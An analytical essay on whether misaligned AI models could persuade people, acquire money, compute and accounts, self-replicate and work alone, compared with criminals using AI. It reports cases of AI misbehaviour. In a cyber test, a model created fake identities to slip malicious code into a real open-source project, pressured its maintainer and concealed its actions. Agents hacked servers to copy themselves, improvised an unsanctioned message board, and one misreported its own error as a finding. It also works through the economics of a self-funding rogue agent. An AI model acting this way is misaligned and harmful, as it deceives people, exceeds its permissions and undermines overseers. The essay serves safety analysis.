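Few people outside a paid study spend 14 minutes talking to a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more natural situation. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

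Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a two-option policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer measure, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, about a tenfold difference. The 21 points are not comparable with the 13 or so in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which used a scale from 0 to 100. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

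The finding is fairly reassuring about propaganda. A company or government that secretly biased a popular chatbot would shift opinion only slightly on any one issue, although a one-point shift across a whole electorate could still matter in a very close vote. The finding is less reassuring about fraud, because a fraudster can raise the subject and ask for money directly.

It is also weak evidence about a misaligned model inside a company. People may go weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy to a chatbot, but engineers who use a model to review code or interpret experiments raise the relevant questions themselves every working day. The engineers may also have no firm opinion before they ask.

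An experiment on advice comes closer to that situation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes work by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, who gave some AI advisers a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, and rated four options before and after talking to an adviser. The biased advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three-quarters of participants still called those advisers helpful.

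Covert influence was weak in one experiment and strong in the other. The most likely explanation is that people resist influence when they already hold a political view but rely heavily on an adviser when they have little other information. However, the participants chose among options in invented scenarios, and their choices had no real consequences for them.

People can find a chatbot convincing without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. This result may differ from that of Hackenburg and colleagues because they told their model to raise money, whereas Cheung's chatbots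 acted as advisers.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the results have carried over to real-world persuasion, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to such models for some time. Linch also thinks AI probably does not yet beat professionals outside the laboratory, but considers persuasion harder to measure than cyber or mathematical ability.

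One possible reason is that reach limits mass persuasion more than skill does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness. This is evidence against large effects on public opinion, but not much evidence about targeted persuasion, because a successful fraud does not show up in opinion polls. A misaligned model that already talks to the right engineer does not need a wider audience.

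### Fake dating apps and a real software project

Fraudsters already use AI for targeted persuasion. Anthropic disrupted one operation that involved a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. The people behind it wanted money, and they could get it from any user who believed the deception. Other attackers look for specific people. GTG-20006, the Russian-linked espionage group, compromised at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and prepared false prompts to get guests to install malware. It used hotel records to identify people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

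In July 2026, a model chose its own human targets. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. Of those runs, 43 used Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. The agents had to break into a simulated network, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

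In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A human maintainer has to approve each change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities. Levy and colleagues report that one fake account submitted the code with a harmless-sounding explanation and another endorsed it. The agent also emailed the maintainer to press for approval and gave false reassurances to a user of the project who asked questions. It then edited its earlier activity to look innocent and considered starting again under a new name. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

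No one had told the agent to deceive anybody. AISI found that it was trying to complete its task, which was hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the test when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. Across all the runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

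The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases came close to it, because preventing harm depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

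The dating apps and the July attempt both relied on false identities, but different things stopped them. Anthropic could cut off the fraudsters' access to its service, but AISI's test, like OpenAI's in the same month, involved no malicious customer. The individual target also mattered more in the July attempt, because Mythos 5 needed approval from someone with authority over one particular project, while the fraudsters could move on from anyone who became suspicious. Refusal closed that route, but the agent also tried others, such as sending strangers files containing malicious code.

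Researchers then replayed the situation to find out whether the agent had mistaken real people for part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave models cyber challenges in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded whether they attacked the software of people unconnected with the task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were unsound. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems.

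AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did not attack less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. This weakens the excuse that the agent thought it was in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might behave worse in real use than in the replays.

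The replays measured the models' propensity to attack, but not how often real maintainers would give in, because no real maintainer took part.

### Trained people with something to lose

Estimates of that success rate still rely largely on judgement. Levy and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, surveyed eight researchers about scenarios in which AI persuasion weakens human control. The researchers rated most of the scenarios as realistic but disagreed about which were riskiest.

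Opinion studies cannot settle the disagreement, because their participants risk nothing by changing their minds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, but none of them had to act on the new opinion or answer for it. A security engineer who grants a model extra permissions may have to explain the decision to a manager, and a serious mistake could end the engineer's career. The engineer can also inspect the code, ask a colleague or wait a day, which participants could not do during a 14-minute chat.

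Knowing more about an issue may help people resist AI persuasion a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But this compares AI with human persuaders, so it does not show how strongly informed people resist either. Knowing about a public policy is also different from being trained to look for deception. Levy and colleagues suggest that a poor argument could make an overseer more suspicious of the model.

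Other features of a workplace could make persuasion easier than in the studies. An engineer may have relied on the same model for months and found it right nearly every time. The request might be small, arrive late on a busy day and resemble many earlier harmless ones. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations between strangers and caution that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. They meant human relationships, and it is unclear how far this applies to a trusted AI assistant.

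A more informative experiment would give experienced engineers real review work and an assistant secretly instructed to get a flaw approved, and would reward correct decisions. It would still leave out the fear of losing a job. The July attempt to pressure the maintainer was more realistic, because the maintainer had a project to protect and experience reviewing code. That attempt failed, but the pressure came from unfamiliar accounts rather than an assistant the maintainer had learned to trust.

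## Acquiring money, computing power and accounts

Hacking and persuasion skills are of limited use to an attacker with nowhere to run its software. An operation lasting more than a few days usually needs money, computing power, credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts) and an identity that banks and service providers accept. Criminals and misaligned models both have to obtain these, but they start from very different positions.

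### What each side starts with

Unlike a criminal, a misaligned model has no legal name, bank account or body. If it left its developer's servers, it would also lose its hardware and probably its accounts. The table compares a criminal with a model that has left those servers.

| What the operation needs | A criminal | A model outside its developer's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Savings or earlier proceeds, and a bank account to receive more | No funds and no bank account |
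| Computing power | A computer at home and a payment card to rent more | Only machines that it rents, borrows or breaks into |
| A capable model | A subscription or a free download | A copy of its own files and hardware that can run them |
| Credentials | Their own, plus any they steal or buy | Any it took along or can steal |
| Legal identity | Genuine documents, or forged ones with a real face to match | None |
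| Physical presence | Can visit a bank or sign for a parcel | Has to persuade or pay someone to do it |

Hardware is a much bigger obstacle for a model acting on its own than for a criminal misusing one. A criminal with a Claude account uses Anthropic's hardware, while a model on its own needs its weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, on a machine with enough memory to run them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes, on two H100 data-centre chips. The most capable closed models may need far more hardware, and they would first have to get their weights past their developers' security.

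An agent could also operate without its own copy of the weights by paying to use a model through a company's service, as ordinary customers do. It would then consist of little more than a scaffold and a password, so it would be easy to move, but the company could stop it by closing the account.

### The rogue replication scenario

Researchers described self-supporting AI agents well before any model was close to being one. In July 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed studying whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), METR did not require the agent to steal its own weights. In 2024 METR published an analysis of "rogue replication" that treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown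 as a separate class of threat.

In this scenario, an agent has to cover its own costs, either lawfully through online work or unlawfully through fraud and theft. It avoids shutdown mainly by spreading copies of itself across many machines with different owners. If it runs on only one rented server, the provider can shut it down by closing one account, but once it has spread, defenders have to find every copy.

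*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expresses this reasoning as two conditions. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over a period covers its running cost over the same period (E[R] ≥ C). That cost includes model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and money wasted on failed attempts. The agent's copies persist when new ones start faster than defenders take old ones down. An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, if it has plenty of money but only one hosting account, closing that account stops it.

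### Tests of the separate steps

In 2025 AISI turned the scenario into RepliBench, a collection of 20 task families. They cover obtaining money, computing power and a model's weights, then setting up a copy of the model on new machines and keeping it running. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and another is to pass the identity checks that financial companies require.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. The measure was lenient because it counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. AISI later reported that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

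These scores measure each step separately, but a real-world agent would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI also simplified the tasks, and considered models unlikely to succeed under real conditions at the end of 2025.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models AISI tested were strongest at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that models did well at obtaining computing power but could not reliably pass identity checks to gain access to cloud services. Their chart relied on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both old by then.

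A model can be good at renting servers but bad at passing the identity checks required to rent them, probably because cloud companies build their services for software to operate. A program with a funded account can order a server with a few documented commands, and more capable models are better at using them. Identity checks are meant to confirm that a particular person is present. They may require a passport, which even a more capable model would not have, or a live video of the holder's face.

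An agent can often avoid identity checks. Many websites ask new users for only an email address. Fake identities like those GPT-6 Astra used in AISI's simulations may be enough for these sites, though not necessarily for a bank. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, since whoever has the digital key controls the money, and that some AI and cloud services accept it as payment.

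An agent may also use an account that a verified person has opened. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents make transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. Although the bank has checked the customer, the customer's agent moves the money. This gives a misaligned model an opportunity it could not have created for itself, and a thief who takes over the agent has the same opportunity.

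### Breaking into a machine instead of renting one

An agent that takes over someone else's server needs neither money nor an identity. In May 2026, Air and colleagues published the results of a test that combined the break-in with self-replication. Earlier experiments on self-replication left out the break-in. Pan and colleagues, for example, gave a Qwen model direct access to a second machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts.

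The researchers instructed each model to break into a server through a flawed website, find login details, copy a complete AI system onto the server and start it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. The table gives the share of runs that produced a working copy, excluding runs in which the model refused.

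| Model | Released | Runs with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model that fits on one data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. In a longer demonstration, the researchers gave it a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy then took over a server in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no one intervened.

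GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its success rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures. The lower figure is relevant to misuse because refusals hinder a criminal, at least until the criminal finds wording that the model accepts. The higher figure is more informative about loss of control, because a model carrying out its own plan would have no reason to refuse.

The test was easy. Each server had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and it stored login details where a real website rarely would. The researchers also told the model which server to attack and made sure that the server had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with such chips that an agent can also reach and exploit. Few machines on the internet have them. The simplicity of the flaws is less of a limitation now than it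 was in May, given how well newer models attack whole networks, but better hacking skills do not make machines with suitable chips more common.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the 10 days a typical company takes to detect an intrusion. On those figures, the agent would easily satisfy Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence. But the comparison favours the agent too much, because it leaves out the time needed to find the next suitable server, and because a program that transfers 119 gigabytes and then occupies expensive chips is easier to notice than an intruder who reads email.

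Criminals could use the same ability to build a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. They would supply the first computer, the model and the instruction. But a criminal who only wants computing power can usually rent it, while a model without money or an identity may have to steal it.

None of these scores shows that models tend to replicate unprompted, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by December 2025. But models have replicated when the situation encouraged it. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models copied themselves under pressure to keep a service running. In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab added a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services.

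Two leading developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. These changes are hard to reconcile with the rise from 6% to 81% in less than a year, unless the companies think other barriers, such as the difficulty of stealing a frontier model's weights, are enough.

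### Stolen keys and other people's accounts

Criminals already steal access to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic described attackers it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. During several intrusions, they stole AI access keys, which are codes that let software use a model and charge the use to a customer's account. An attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

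A stolen API key provides most of what an operation needs. The victim pays for the model, the AI company supplies the hardware, and the activity appears under the victim's name. The key would be just as useful to a misaligned model trying to keep running on a commercial service. The victim or the provider can cancel a key in moments, so a long operation would need a steady supply of stolen keys.

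One of the attackers had built a supply of passwords and keys by using ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for any that developers had left inside. The attacker also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. An AI agent could do the searching without a bank account or a body, but it would need a way to receive money from a shop like this one, most obviously cryptocurrency.

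Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Companies pay bug bounties to people who report security flaws, so this income would have appeared legitimate.

During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents stored stolen material in one outsider's account and relayed their traffic through another outsider's cloud workspace. The agents did not need to earn money because OpenAI was paying for their hardware.

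### Lawful income

A model that could support itself through legitimate work would attract much less attention than one that stole money. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best available measure of this ability. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's.

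In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. An agent at the 2025 level would have failed nearly every client, while one at Fable 5.2's level would satisfy about two in five. That rate is poor for a professional but may be enough for a worker that costs little and can work around the clock.

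The index measures only the quality of finished work. The agent receives the project, so it does not have to find a client, win the job against other bidders, pass a freelance platform's identity check, collect payment, deal with complaints or recover from a bad review. An agent could therefore do well on the index and still lose money. Qu and colleagues add that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together.

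There is little evidence of agents actually earning money. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An owner's account presumably received the money.

### The monthly cost of one copy

A rough calculation shows how close a model is to supporting itself. Suppose one copy of a large model runs continuously on two rented H100 chips. Air and colleagues put the price at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair, so a 30-day month costs $3,600 to $5,760, or $4,680 at the midpoint of $6.50 an hour.

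The income estimate assumes that clients offer the agent 60 projects a month at $200 each and pay only for work as good as a professional's. It also assumes that the model does this work as well as Fable 5.2, which is generous for a model that fits on two chips. The agent would then be paid for 41.3% of the projects and earn 60 × $200 × 0.413, or about $4,960 a month, which is $280 more than its costs. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

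| Assumption changed | Monthly income | Monthly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,960 | $4,680 | $280 gain |
| Chips cost $5 an hour | $4,960 | $3,600 | $1,360 gain |
| Chips cost $8 an hour | $4,960 | $5,760 | $800 loss |
| Work succeeds 2.5% of the time, as in October 2025 | $300 | $4,680 | $4,380 loss |
| Clients offer 10 projects instead of 60 | $830 | $4,680 | $3,850 loss |
| The agent cannot pass the platform's identity check | $0 | $4,680 | $4,680 loss |
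| The agent runs on stolen hardware and earns nothing | $0 | $0 | Breaks even |

The price of chips has little effect on the result. A year earlier, the quality of the agent's work would have decided it, because at a success rate of 2.5% the agent would have needed clients to offer it more than 900 projects a month. At 41.3%, it needs 57. The result now depends mainly on the assumed amount of paid work clients will offer a stranger that cannot prove its identity, which the Remote Labor Index does not measure.

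The answer is similar for an agent that pays to use Fable 5.2 itself. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million it writes. An agent that read 10 million tokens a day and wrote 1 million would pay $120 a day, or $3,600 a month. It would get the full ability behind the 41.3% score without needing any chips, but it would depend on an account that Anthropic could close.

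The running costs of smaller models are easier to cover. Air and colleagues put the rent for a single A100, which can run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 a month. The blog-writing agent's $200 a week comes to about $860 a month, enough to cover the low end of that range. But a model of this size would probably win and complete less freelance work, so it may still not earn enough to pay its rent.

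A criminal pays the same prices as a model but faces fewer obstacles. The two bug bounties, which total $7,000, would pay to rent two H100s for about six weeks, and a person with a bank account can receive the money. A criminal can also run at a loss for months while hoping for one large extortion payment. A model without savings would have to cover its costs almost from the first day or use hardware someone else was paying for.

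A person could also supply the identity the model lacks. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share their earnings with the developers who launch them, because this gives developers a reason to build them. The developer could open the accounts and pay the first month's bill. If the developer later lost interest, the agent might keep running as long as the accounts stayed open and the clients kept paying.

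## Working alone over long periods

An agent that tries to fund itself has to keep working month after month, with nobody to correct its mistakes. Other operations also require sustained work. An intrusion has several stages, and the July attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project took 34 hours of false identities, emails and cover-ups. A model that can do every step but loses track of the task after an hour can help with such an operation but can't carry it out alone.

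The ability to work alone for long periods therefore makes the other three capabilities more valuable. It saves criminals labour. In one part of GTG-1002's espionage campaign, an operator spent at most 10 minutes reviewing up to 4 hours of Claude's work. At that rate, one person could in principle supervise 24 agents at once. A misaligned model depends on the ability even more, because no one will take over when it gets stuck.

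### How errors add up

A long task takes many steps, and one uncorrected error can make the whole task fail. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For 100 steps, the chance is about 0.6%.

Small gains in reliability let an agent work alone for much longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, almost the same rate as for a 20-step task at 95% per step. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% therefore lets it work about five times as long with a similar chance of success.

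An agent can achieve the same gain by noticing and repairing its errors before they do damage. If it makes an error with probability *e* at each step and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. In the table, the error rate stays at 5% per step and only the share of errors repaired varies.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
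|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 98% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors is about 100 times as likely to finish a 100-step task as one that repairs none. In a criminal operation, people can repair some of the errors, as GTG-1002's operators did when they checked Claude's results, but a model acting without human direction has to notice its own mistakes.

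Some errors can't be repaired. A wrong password usually delays an attacker by only a second or two, but an engineer who becomes suspicious of a request will probably stay suspicious. The ability to repair errors therefore helps more with hacking than with persuasion.

An agent that has to stay hidden is also more likely to be caught the longer it runs. If its overseers had a 20% chance of noticing it each day, it would have about a 21% chance of lasting a week undetected and a 0.1% chance of lasting 30 days. Sustained activity led to GTG-1002's detection.

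Real errors, however, are not independent. METR tested an agent running on GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help only with the last group. A criminal can give the agent the tasks it is good at and do the others personally or hire someone to do them, but a model acting alone cannot hand off a step that it always fails.

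### How researchers measure time horizons

Counting the steps in a task is impractical because there is no agreed definition of a step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, proposed measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. In its simplest form, the curve is

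P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β were 1, for example, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% one.

A time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The total amount of work does not matter either, so METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task would be debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

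A fraudster who sends 100,000 scam messages is repeating a short task, and a model that can work alone only for short periods can do most of it. Breaking into a well-defended network is a long task because each stage depends on what the attacker found in the previous one. Surviving outside a developer's control is also a long task for a model.

### METR's latest figures

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", according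 to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The trend is also steeper than it first looked. The first horizon data METR published, in 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, close to the 4.7 months that AISI found for cyber tasks. With a four-month doubling time, horizons grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

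The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and was using estimates for the others.

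In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value behind an estimate of 16 hours could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

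Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

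*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

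### From hours to days

AI systems can now work alone for long periods on technical tasks, according to evidence that has emerged since February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues judged that they could not yet do so. In April, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including a rewrite of a program with 16,000 lines of code. GPT-6 Astra also typically spent about 43 hours breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network.

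The judgement is better supported for open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None of them did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports October tests of earlier models, in which the two best scored 65%. The score is the share of Epoch's requirements that the work met. The models may have done less than 65% of the job, because the requirements they missed may be the hardest. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models produced.

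One of the October failures shows how an unnoticed error spreads. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures caused by its own mistake as an important finding about the models. In November, Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Both habits lower the share of errors that an agent repairs (see the earlier table).

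Hacking gives an agent much clearer feedback than research does, since a stolen password either works or fails. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Epoch's results are therefore weak evidence that agents cannot sustain a break-in, and stronger evidence that they would struggle to run a business or decide what to do after escaping. This weakness at open-ended work protects against loss of control more than against misuse, since a criminal can make the difficult decisions and leave the technical work to the agent.

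*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers a harsher critique. It compares horizons based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, a model with a benchmark-based horizon of 33 hours would manage one hour of real research work. The benchmark-based horizons were extrapolated from an index of other test scores rather than measured by METR, which probably adds some error. A gap this large is still hard to dismiss, and METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work.

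### Attackers who delegate whole operations

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives some idea of how far attackers already rely on agents. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

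The score adds three parts: how threatening the person behind the account is, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or potential impact is. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces working code for a self-spreading attack. The user intends no harm, so a multiplied score would be zero.

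A simplified version with three equally weighted parts shows the difference. If a case scores 0 for the user's intent, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.9 for potential impact, multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 1.8 out of 3, or 60 out of 100. Huang and colleagues had good reason to multiply their scores for loss of control, because they wanted to predict failures, which occur only when every component is present. Guru and colleagues wanted to decide which cases deserve attention, so a high score on their scale doesn't predict that an attack will succeed.

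The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but attackers also began asking for more help with tasks inside networks they had already entered, such as finding accounts and automatically copying data out.

Most still used Claude mainly to prepare. About 69% used it to help develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move between systems inside a network. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

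GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Technical skill was also a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous attackers stand out for their orchestration, meaning that they build a scaffold that lets a model chain together the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. Using an agent did not set them apart, because 80% of the accounts had misused the agent Claude Code.

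The comparison makes a good case that the number of techniques does not explain the danger. The evidence that orchestration explains it is weaker. MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not count it across the 832 accounts, and their argument rests largely on one group, GTG-1002. That group also broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which would have raised its score however it had organised the work. The conclusion is still plausible, because an attacker can do more with thirty techniques that run in sequence automatically than with the same thirty connected by hand.

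The sample is also limited to people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. It excludes attackers who avoided detection and anyone who used only another company's model or a downloaded one. The rise to 56% therefore reflects a changing mix of known offenders on one company's service. It doesn't measure how many attackers there are or how quickly their number is growing.

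### Agents that would not give up

The July intrusion produced unusually direct evidence about persistence in agents that no one had told to attack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model across many attempts. The agents improvised an unsanctioned message board inside a service meant for downloading software, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were from this unsolved group. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

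Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of text that a model may generate while working through a problem. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning effort than its products do, to measure their full ability. This gave the agents more chances to probe the environment that confined them, and more time left over after the legitimate methods had failed.

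The two findings are hard to separate, because agents probably spend more effort on tasks they can't solve. They also can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity to be unusually persistent. But customers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and they will let agents spend more effort as the jobs they delegate get longer.

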